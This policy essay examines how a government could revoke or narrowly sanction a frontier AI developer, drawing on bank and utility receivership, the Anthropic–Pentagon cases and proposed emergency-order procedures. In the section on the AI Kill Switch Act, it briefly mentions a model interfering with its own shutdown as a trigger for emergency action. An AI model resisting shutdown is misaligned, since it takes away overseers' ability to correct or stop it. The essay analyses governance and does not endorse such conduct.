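A government could probably close an AI developer without cutting off most of its customers, but only if another company was ready to run its models and the models were safe to keep using. Regulators can already replace the owners of a failed bank or water company while the service continues. They mostly do this to companies that have run out of money, and the British government has hesitated for more than two years to do it to Thames Water. The US has no such procedure for AI developers. Suspending one model or limiting a developer's growth would avoid much of the disruption.

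### What would happen after a revocation

If a regulator revoked the license of a developer that takes in $17 billion a quarter, with immediate effect, customers would lose a service they were paying nearly $190 million a day for. When Anthropic switched off Fable and Mythos in June 2026, customers could fall back on its other models. A revocation would cover every model, so customers would have to move to a rival, which might not have enough chips to serve them. Cloud companies could rent the closed developer's idle chips to its rivals, but that would probably take weeks.

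Customers that switched in a hurry could also make mistakes without noticing. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) explains that an AI system can keep answering while its decisions get worse, and software built to detect outages will not detect the decline. A bank that moved its fraud checks to an unfamiliar model overnight could have this problem. British and EU banks may be better prepared than most companies, because financial rules already require them to test AI systems that support important services.

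In the first month, the developer would have almost no revenue but would still owe money to cloud suppliers, landlords and lenders. It would probably file for bankruptcy, which would stop creditors from seizing its property one by one. Its staff would start to leave. California law voids most contracts that forbid employees from joining a competitor, and foreign workers on H-1B visas normally have only 60 days to find a new employer or leave the country.

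Creditors would press for a quick sale because the model would be worth much less by the end of the first year. Frontier models lose their value within months as newer ones appear, according to *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). The developer's data might hold its value better. In *The New Distressed Asset*, the law firm Spencer Fane describes a market of funds and companies looking for training data in AI bankruptcies. Some of the developer's data would be users' private conversations, which a court would need to keep out of the sale.

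### Why the danger could outlast the company

Closing a developer ends its training and sales, but its model weights and expertise can go elsewhere. Cloud companies and outside testers may hold copies of the weights. The regulator would have to find all of these copies, and it could not recall any that had leaked.

The staff could also take up the same work at a rival. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. They stayed because the company reinstated him within five days, but the episode suggests that most of a developer's expertise could move quickly. Such a move might make the work safer if the new employer was more careful. If the same managers rebuilt the same project under another company's license, the revocation would only have delayed them.

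*Who Can Say No?* (2026) warns that a developer facing a shutdown might also restructure or move abroad. The US could use export law to bar the developer from sending its weights overseas, and the developer couldn't easily move its data centers. But its researchers could start again in any country that offered them enough chips.

The home government might not want the model to disappear either. *A frontier AI company should shut down*, a forum post about developers closing voluntarily, predicts that the US government would demand the weights, chips and research for national security reasons. The public would then lose the model while government agencies kept using it.

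A developer's security would probably get worse as it ran out of money. Anthropic warns in its June framework that theft or secret copying can make an otherwise safe model dangerous, and wants developers to guard against their own staff as well as outsiders. A bankrupt developer would lose its security engineers just as hundreds of unhappy employees left with knowledge of its systems. NetSPI's *When Your AI Provider Goes Bankrupt* predicts a "security vacuum" when AI providers collapse, though NetSPI sells security services and has an interest in saying so.

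Creditors would have some reason to pay to guard a model's weights. Companies usually protect weights only as trade secrets, if at all, according to the law firm Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, and a leaked secret is worth little to a buyer. But that reason fades as the model becomes commercially obsolete, even though the model could still help someone attack a computer network.

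A very large fine or court judgment could cause the same problems without revocation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considered it very plausible that a sudden liability of about $20 billion would bankrupt most of the AI startups it examined. The largest developers have since grown a great deal, but smaller ones would still be at risk.

### How banks and utilities replace a failing owner

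When US regulators close a bank, the FDIC becomes its receiver and takes control from the owners and managers. If there is no buyer yet, the FDIC can move the accounts into a bridge bank, a temporary bank that it runs until it finds a buyer. California closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday, March 10, 2023, and customers could use a bridge bank the following Monday. First Citizens Bank agreed to buy most of the bridge bank two weeks later. Silicon Valley Bank's shareholders lost their investment.

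This was quick partly because the government guaranteed all of the bank's deposits, including those above the insured limit. *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, by the think tank New Consensus, calls that guarantee a subsidy to the technology industry and criticizes the FDIC for usually selling failed banks to larger ones, which makes the next failure harder to handle. JPMorgan Chase, already the largest US bank, bought First Republic in 2023. If a regulator gave a closed developer's customers to its biggest rival, closing that rival later would be even harder.

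Britain has a similar procedure for utilities, called special administration, in which the High Court appoints an administrator to keep the service running while the company restructures and looks for buyers. The government used it in November 2021 when Bulb, an energy supplier with more than 1.5 million customers, ran out of money. Customers kept their gas and electricity, and a rival, Octopus, took over the business a year later.

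### Thames Water

Thames Water has been a much harder case. It supplies 16 million customers in and around London, has polluted rivers, and owed £19.81 billion at the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Thames Water Debt Reaches £19.81 Billion as Ofwat Reviews Rescue Plan* (2026). In 2024 its shareholders gave up on the company, and Ofwat, the water regulator, began monitoring it more closely. The government still had not put it into special administration by early December 2026.

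The law lets the government seek special administration if a water company becomes insolvent or fails to perform its basic functions. A committee of MPs found that the rules on poor performance are so vague that using them would risk a legal battle, which apparently leaves insolvency as the only credible route (EFRA Committee's *Reject Thames Water investors* (2026)). In *Thames Water* (2026), the campaign group Good Law Project disagrees with ministers about the law and accuses them of "muddying the waters".

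Fines have not solved the problem. The committee expects Thames to incur more than £900 million in penalties over five years, and describes a "doom loop" in which fines leave the company with less money to fix the failures that caused them. An AI developer short of cash could have the same difficulty if it were fined for weak security.

Thames Water has also avoided insolvency so far. In July it had enough money to last into the final quarter of the year (Norman, 2026, *Thames Water to run out of money by end of the year*). But its creditors did not want to lose control and agreed to extend debts due in 2027 until March 2028. A court will consider the extension on January 13 (Wraight, 2026, *Thames Water signs support deal with creditors*).

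The threat of public control may still have improved the creditors' offer. In June the environment secretary, Emma Reynolds, said she was "not convinced" by their plan and was ready for any outcome (Terra Daily's *UK govt opposes private rescue bid for Thames Water*). In December the creditors raised the new equity from £3.35 billion to £3.5 billion and offered the government a "golden share", which would let ministers enforce the new owners' promises. Reuters' *Thames Water's creditors offer $4.58 billion in equity in rescue bid* (2026) links that concession to the creditors' wish to avoid public ownership.

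The creditors would also write off £6.4 billion of senior debt and ensure that the company paid all its outstanding Ofwat fines. According to *Thames Water board recommends L&VW recapitalisation to Ofwat* (Wraight, 2026), Thames's board recommended the plan on December 1, but Ofwat has yet to decide whether to adjust the company's spending and performance settlement for 2025 to 2030, as the plan requires.

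A law that allowed special administration only for insolvent AI developers would be even less useful as a punishment. A reckless developer with growing sales might never become insolvent, and if it did, investors might keep lending to it. The law would need to specify what conduct justified a takeover, such as repeatedly lying to safety testers, in terms clear enough for a court to apply.

### How to keep an AI service running

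Bank accounts and tap water are still safe to use after the company providing them fails, but an AI service may itself be dangerous. If a developer lied about its finances or ignored its regulator but its models were safe, a new operator could keep running them. If its newest model helped people make weapons, a new operator would have to withdraw it, and customers would need a replacement.

The think tank New Consensus has proposed the most detailed AI version of receivership, but only for developers that fail financially. A new federal agency, funded by levies on the industry, could seize a failing developer, remove its managers and run it as a "bridge entity". It could also stop anyone from deleting the weights. The developer would then become a public research institute. New Consensus worries that an ordinary bankruptcy court might sell the weights to a foreign adversary, though the US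 government can already block foreign purchases on security grounds.

The idea of appointing a government manager to run a solvent developer is inferred from other industries. Britain came close to doing this in April 2025, when Parliament passed a law in one day letting ministers direct British Steel's plant in Scunthorpe because the company's Chinese owner was about to close the furnaces. An AI manager could stop training, keep enough staff to run and guard the models, and pay them out of customers' fees. But the staff could refuse to cooperate, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023. Government control can also be hard to end. The US took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008 and still controlled them more than 15 years later.

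Transferring a model to another operator might require fewer of the developer's staff. Amazon and Google already sell access to Claude from their own data centers, so a cloud company could probably keep an existing model running for some months. The regulator could let the cloud company serve current customers but forbid it to use the weights for training. The new operator would still need people who understand the model's safeguards, since users keep finding ways around them.

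If no one was going to run the model, the government would have to decide whether to keep the weights. *Proof of Retention* estimates that storing them costs only a few hundred dollars a year, or about $10,000 over 30 years with backups. Guarding a dangerous model would cost far more. Deleting the weights would remove the risk of theft, but it would also destroy evidence and leave the developer with nothing to restore if it won an appeal. A regulator also couldn't easily tell whether the developer had kept a secret copy. A government laboratory could hold one sealed copy while inspectors looked for others.

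Customers would often be better off with an older model than with none. *Deployment Corrections* (2023) recommended that developers offer a previous model when they have to withdraw one, especially for safety-critical uses. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced as H.R. 9917, would have the Secretary of Homeland Security consider requiring developers to be able to move customers to an earlier version or a backup system. If the developer's license were revoked, someone else would have to run that version.

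This would all work better if the developer had planned for it. Large US banks must already write "living wills" that explain how regulators could close them safely. New Consensus would require important AI developers to keep detailed technical documents, plans for continuing their main services, and copies of their code with an outside party. A plan for revocation would also need to list every copy of the weights, name an operator that had agreed to take over, and set aside enough money for several months of security.

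Customers can also prepare. TechTarget advises companies to cover shutdowns in their contracts with AI suppliers. These plans would make the threat of revocation more credible by reducing what customers would lose. But a developer has little reason to write a good plan for its own closure, so the regulator would have to test it, perhaps by making the developer switch a few willing customers to the backup for a day.

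Developers could share the cost of a shutdown. A proposal published by Lawfare, modeled on the US associations that cover failed insurers, would make frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them couldn't pay. A similar fund could pay to guard the weights of a developer that has been shut down. Sharing the cost might also give developers a reason to report a reckless rival early.

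### Narrower sanctions

A regulator could avoid most of these difficulties by restricting what a developer does and leaving it in business.

**Suspending one model** is the only one of these sanctions that the US has used on a frontier developer. The regulator can easily check whether a public service is off, but needs access to the developer's systems to check whether the model is still being used internally.

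The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary issue emergency orders requiring developers to suspend a model's users or shut the model down. The Act would require audits, on-site inspections or other technical checks after an order. Developers who disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day, only about a tenth of the hypothetical developer's daily revenue. The Secretary could act only after a serious incident, such as one in which a model killed at least ten people or interfered with its own shutdown. The bill could therefore be used to stop a malfunctioning model, but not to punish a developer for lying about its tests.

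**Barring new training runs** would spare current customers but leave a dangerous model on sale, as a ban on new releases would. Inspectors would also have to distinguish training from serving customers, because the same chips can do both. This would be easier if developers had to announce large training runs in advance, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes. The paper suggests that some runs might eventually need regulators' approval, as rocket launches do.

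**Capping a developer's computing** is an option we infer from the cap on Wells Fargo's assets. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow a narrower measure, a temporary limit on the computing used for one model. A company-wide cap would force the developer to choose between training and serving more customers, so training would cost it sales. But a determined developer could raise prices, accept losing some customers and train anyway. The regulator would also have to review the limit regularly, because more efficient methods would let the developer do more with the same chips.

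**Removing management** would help most when executives hid problems or overruled their safety staff. Regulators have made banks, a nuclear utility and ZTE replace senior people, but extending these precedents to a solvent AI developer is again an inference. Checking who holds a title is much easier than checking who gives the orders, especially if a former chief executive still controls the votes. OpenAI's staff brought Altman back against the wishes of the board that had fired him. A government order would be harder to reverse, but a mass resignation could leave the new managers unable to run the models safely.

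| Sanction | Harm to customers | Effect on the danger | Ease of checking | Likelihood of use | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend one model | Moderate; low if a substitute exists | High for that model, unless copies have leaked | Easy for public use, hard for internal use | High for a few weeks | Used in 2026; in several bills |
| Bar new training runs | Low at first | High for future models, none for current ones | Moderate with advance notice and access to data centers | Moderate; rivals would gain ground | Proposed for AI |
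| Cap computing growth | Low at first, then higher prices or slower service | Gradual | Moderate; someone must count rented chips too | Moderate; untested in AI | Inferred from banking |
| Remove management | Low unless staff leave | Depends on the successors | Easy for job titles, hard for real influence | Moderate, probably through a settlement | Inferred from other industries |

The right sanction depends on what went wrong. If a developer released a model with a serious flaw and then hid the test results, a regulator could suspend that model, keep an older one on sale, and bar new training runs until new managers had opened the records to inspectors. Customers would still have a service, though a somewhat worse one. If the developer refused, the regulator could still revoke its license, and a new operator could take over the older model, which would already be running.

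## What stops revocation from being used against political opponents?

US law protects companies fairly well against politically motivated sanctions in ordinary cases, but much less when officials cite national security, as they probably would in any serious dispute over a frontier model. A good compromise is to let officials impose a brief sanction immediately, but require them to convince a judge before extending it. Critics reasonably fear that officials would use any licensing power against companies they dislike, but the lack of a licensing law did not stop officials from taking a leading model off the market in 2026.

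### Why abuse weakens deterrence

A sanction deters violations only if a developer is safer obeying the rules than breaking them. In the earlier example, a 40 percent chance of a suspension costing $11 billion was just enough to deter a developer that would gain $4 billion by skipping its safety tests.

Now suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that officials will suspend the developer for political reasons, whether or not it runs the tests. If it runs them, it still expects to lose $1.1 billion. If it skips them, it has a 46 percent chance of suspension for one reason or the other, and expects to lose $5.06 billion. Skipping the tests adds only $3.96 billion to its expected losses, which is less than it gains by skipping them, so the threat of suspension no longer deters it.

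Favoritism does even more damage, because a developer that is sure its friends in government will overlook a violation expects no penalty. It may gain more by spending on lobbyists than on safety tests.

This problem arose in the Pentagon case, where Judge Lin concluded from the government's own filings that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by accepting the Pentagon's terms at the deadline, because officials said they would still have worried that it might secretly alter its models (Northern District of California). If she was right, other developers have less reason to give in to such demands. The appeals court, however, thought Anthropic's refusal had caused its exclusion, which implies that agreeing would have helped.

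### What US law normally requires

The U.S. Code (5 U.S.C. 558(c)) normally gives a license holder notice and a chance to comply before revocation. A developer that did break a rule can therefore keep its license by fixing the problem, which makes a minor violation less useful as an excuse to shut the developer down.

Officials acting against a frontier model would nearly always invoke the public safety exception, so an AI law should define an emergency more narrowly.

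This rule also protects only companies that have a license. The NRC gives the same protection to holders of registration certificates, and an AI law could do the same. Anthropic had neither, so Lin relied partly on a neighboring provision, section 558(b), which bars agencies from imposing sanctions that no law authorizes.

The Constitution gives some protection even to companies that don't hold a license. The Pentagon listed Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, as a "Chinese military company". In August 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the government should first have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing, because officials had shown no particular need for urgency. But the court found only procedural errors, so it sent the decision back to the Pentagon without canceling it, which left Hesai on the list.

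An agency must give genuine reasons that fit its evidence. Lin found several signs that the Pentagon's reasons were a pretext. Hegseth publicly ordered Anthropic's designation, and officials wrote the memo justifying it one business day later. The rules called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from the official negotiating the contract. The government's explanation also changed during the lawsuit. An AI law could guard against this by requiring the agency to finish gathering its evidence before it announces a decision, and by barring anyone who negotiates with a developer from working on the case against it.

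The First Amendment forbids the government from punishing a company for its speech. To prove retaliation, the company must show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government took serious action against it, and that the speech led to the action. Both courts in the Anthropic cases accepted that the company met the first two conditions, but they disagreed about whether its speech led to the government's action.

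The appeals court emphasized that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding and that the Pentagon had kept working with it. The Pentagon acted only when negotiations over a contract term failed, according to the extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Lin noted that Anthropic's contract limits were two years old, and that officials first called the company a risk after the dispute became public. She put the burden on the government to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had kept quiet.

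When a company refuses a demand and explains its refusal in public, it is hard to tell whether officials sanctioned it for the refusal or for the public explanation. A court could decide more easily if the law listed the violations that justify a sanction. If the company had committed none of them, the sanction would be unlawful whatever the officials' motives. If it had committed one, it could still show that officials had ignored the same violation by a less outspoken rival.

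These protections do little to prevent favoritism. Courts rarely review an agency's decision not to punish someone, and a spared company has no reason to complain.

### How national security claims weaken these protections

The 2018 law that the Pentagon used against Anthropic lets an agency delay notice if it finds an "urgent national security interest". The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had treated the company fairly by notifying it promptly after the decision and then letting it object. Lin, considering the other designation, held that Anthropic should have had a chance to object before the decision.

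The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* section on export controls exempts the Commerce Department's export decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. The exemption covers the rules on notice and the usual right to challenge an agency in court, with two narrow exceptions. An earlier export law had a similar exemption, and the National Academies wrote that until Congress amended that law in 1988, the department's decisions were "nearly impossible to challenge effectively in court". A developer can still argue that an order is unconstitutional or that Congress never authorized it, but would have trouble challenging it merely as unreasonable.

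Secrecy makes it harder to test the government's reasons, because a developer cannot rebut evidence it has not seen. Judges are also more reluctant to question officials' judgments about security. According to CCIA, the appeals court said national security assessments call for "more deference". When Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the President, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

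Court delays add to the harm. The appeals court agreed to hear Anthropic's case quickly but still took until September 25, 206 days after Hegseth signed the designation. The exclusion remained in force throughout. An official who only wants to hurt a company for a few months may not care about eventually losing in court.

### The safeguards Anthropic proposes

In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic offers lawmakers several safeguards against abuse that they could combine. The agency would have to ask a court to impose a sanction. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, the agency could impose a provisional sanction itself, which would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.

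The agency could also act only on one of the framework's listed violations, such as an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own view of how dangerous a model was. It would have to hold models with equivalent capabilities to the same standards, and developers could challenge sanctions through a fast-track court process.

The rule on equal treatment might have helped in June, when Anthropic said that less capable models still on sale could find the same flaws that Fable could. Officials would have had to explain why they treated Fable differently. The rule would do less for a developer whose model is well ahead of all the others, because no comparable model would exist.

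Limiting the agency to listed violations could delay urgent action. If intelligence officers learned that a model was helping terrorists but its evaluator had missed the danger, the agency might have to wait for a new evaluation. The list also leaves room for abuse. Officials would still decide whether an evaluator was "sufficiently" qualified or had enough time, so a hostile agency could reject one evaluator after another.

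Anthropic suggests the government could eventually do the evaluations itself. That would reduce the risk of developers choosing lenient evaluators, but it would weaken the safeguard, because the same government could both find the violation and seek the punishment.

### The case against approval powers

In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) argues that an agency with the power to approve AI models would probably punish companies the government disliked. He compares it with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which he says has imposed extra reviews on drugs for political reasons. He thinks the risk is greater for AI because people use it to write and express opinions.

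Officials could abuse this power without rejecting a model. The James Madison Institute, a think tank, points out that a government able to block a developer's revenue can demand concessions. It might start by asking for better security and later ask for limits on the model's answers about politics. A developer losing sales every day has a strong reason to agree, and the public might never learn of the deal.

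David Sacks raised a different objection in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). Regulatory capture means an industry gains control of its own regulator. In March 2026 Sacks said the company wanted a "permissioning regime in Washington for chips and models", according to MRC Free Speech America's *David Sacks Calls Out Anthropic's Regulatory Plot* (2026). Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called the October accusation "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

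Sacks's charge has some economic logic. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues that getting approval is expensive, which burdens new companies more than established ones. But Anthropic's framework would cover only developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development, so most startups would be exempt. The rules could still discourage a medium-sized company from growing past the threshold.

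The federal government sanctioned Anthropic twice in 2026, which makes it hard to believe that the company had captured it. But a future administration might be friendlier to Anthropic and hostile to its rivals, so different presidents could use the same law for favoritism or revenge.

In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Constantin (2026) reports that Sacks would rely instead on product liability, with courts making developers pay for the harm their products caused. One advantage is that judges and juries are harder for a president to control than an agency is. But people can normally sue only after the harm has happened, and a developer that caused a catastrophe could not pay for all of it. The EU's strict liability rules take effect on December 9, 2026, and should provide some evidence of how well liability works.

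### Why informal pressure can be worse

Londoño dislikes FDA-style approval but thinks the current American system is "somehow worse than a formal licensing process". A licensing agency has to give technical reasons that scientists can criticize, offer an appeal, and stay within the powers Congress gave it. Under the current system, Anthropic had to negotiate in private to get Fable back. Londoño wants Congress to pass a law with clear standards that apply only to significant risks.

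In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Reddy explains how even a voluntary system can become hard to refuse. The government's test for which models are covered is classified, so a developer has to take part to learn whether its model qualifies. The government also helps choose the partners who get early access, and a developer that stays out may lose business to one that cooperates.

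Londoño's comparison seems right. Even without a licensing law, officials can already use export controls and supply chain designations against a developer. A new law would reduce abuse only if it replaced these tools. The FRONTIER Act would partly do this by letting only the Commerce Secretary restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk. Other officials could presumably still restrict it by citing another reason, such as foreign espionage.

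### How an emergency order could work

Suppose an independent evaluator reports that a developer's new model gives practical help with making a biological weapon, and that a simple trick defeats its safeguards. The model brings in half of the developer's $17 billion in quarterly revenue, or about $93 million a day. The hypothetical order below combines Anthropic's ideas with parts of the FRONTIER Act and ARI's blueprint.

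| Time | Who decides | Evidence required | Status of the model | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | The head of the agency, with its chief scientist's written agreement | The evaluator's report, and written reasons why the danger cannot wait | Off the market; older models stay on sale | Offer a fix or ask a judge for an immediate hearing |
| By day 3 | The agency | It hands over its unclassified evidence and shows the rest to lawyers with security clearance | Still off | Run its own tests |
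| By day 14 | A federal judge, advised by an expert whom the court chooses | Substantial evidence of a listed violation and a serious danger | Returns automatically unless the judge extends the order | Question witnesses and present its results |
| Up to day 104 | The same judge | Proof that the danger continues | Off until the developer fixes the problem, for at most 90 more days | Appeal, with a ruling due within 30 days |

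The agency acts before the hearing because the model could do harm in the meantime. Would-be attackers would also learn from two weeks' public notice where to look and how long they had. Lin accepts in the ruling that the government can sometimes act before a hearing, for example by freezing a suspected terrorist group's money before the group can move it.

If the evaluator was wrong, a 14-day suspension would cost the developer about $1.3 billion, compared with about $280 million for the 72 hours in ARI's blueprint and $4.2 billion for the FRONTIER Act's 45 days. A shorter order limits the damage from a mistake or an abuse, but the agency might not be able to repeat the evaluator's tests in three days. A judge with incomplete evidence might then put a dangerous model back on sale or defer to the agency. Fourteen days is a guess at a reasonable compromise between these risks.

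The law would also have to stop the agency from issuing a new order on the same facts as soon as the old one ended. It should require the agency to publish its conditions for lifting an order, and limit those conditions to fixing the violation. Otherwise officials could use the suspension to get unrelated promises from the developer.

A president could still pressure the head of the agency to act against a critic, and could perhaps replace a chief scientist who objected. But the agency could not begin revoking a license without an evaluator's report, and it would have to go before a judge within two weeks.

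This procedure might not have returned Fable to the market much sooner, because a judge would have ruled by June 26 and the government lifted its order on June 30. But officials would have had to put their evidence in writing, and Anthropic could have challenged it without having to make a deal.

### Could an international body make the decision more trustworthy?

An international body could supply the evaluator's report. If its experts found that an American developer had broken agreed limits, the developer would have trouble claiming that the revocation was politically motivated. If they found no violation, a president who still wanted to close the company would have to justify the decision. A treaty could require a finding of violation before any permanent revocation, but let governments issue short-term emergency orders without one.

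A public finding would also expose favoritism, which American courts seldom correct. If the body reported a violation and the home government did nothing, voters and other countries would know.

But foreign experts can also be biased. France might gain if an American rival of Mistral closed, and China would gain more. The body could choose its experts by lot from countries without a frontier developer, though some of those countries depend heavily on the US or China. The body would also need access to models that developers and governments want to keep secret. The organization that Trager and colleagues proposed would need a larger role to judge a single developer, because it would leave inspections to domestic regulators.

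The home government and its courts should still make the final decision, because they can hear the developer's defense and weigh the harm to its customers. A US judge could treat the international finding as strong evidence without being bound by it. But the finding would protect a developer only from false safety accusations, so it would not have helped Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, which was about contract terms.
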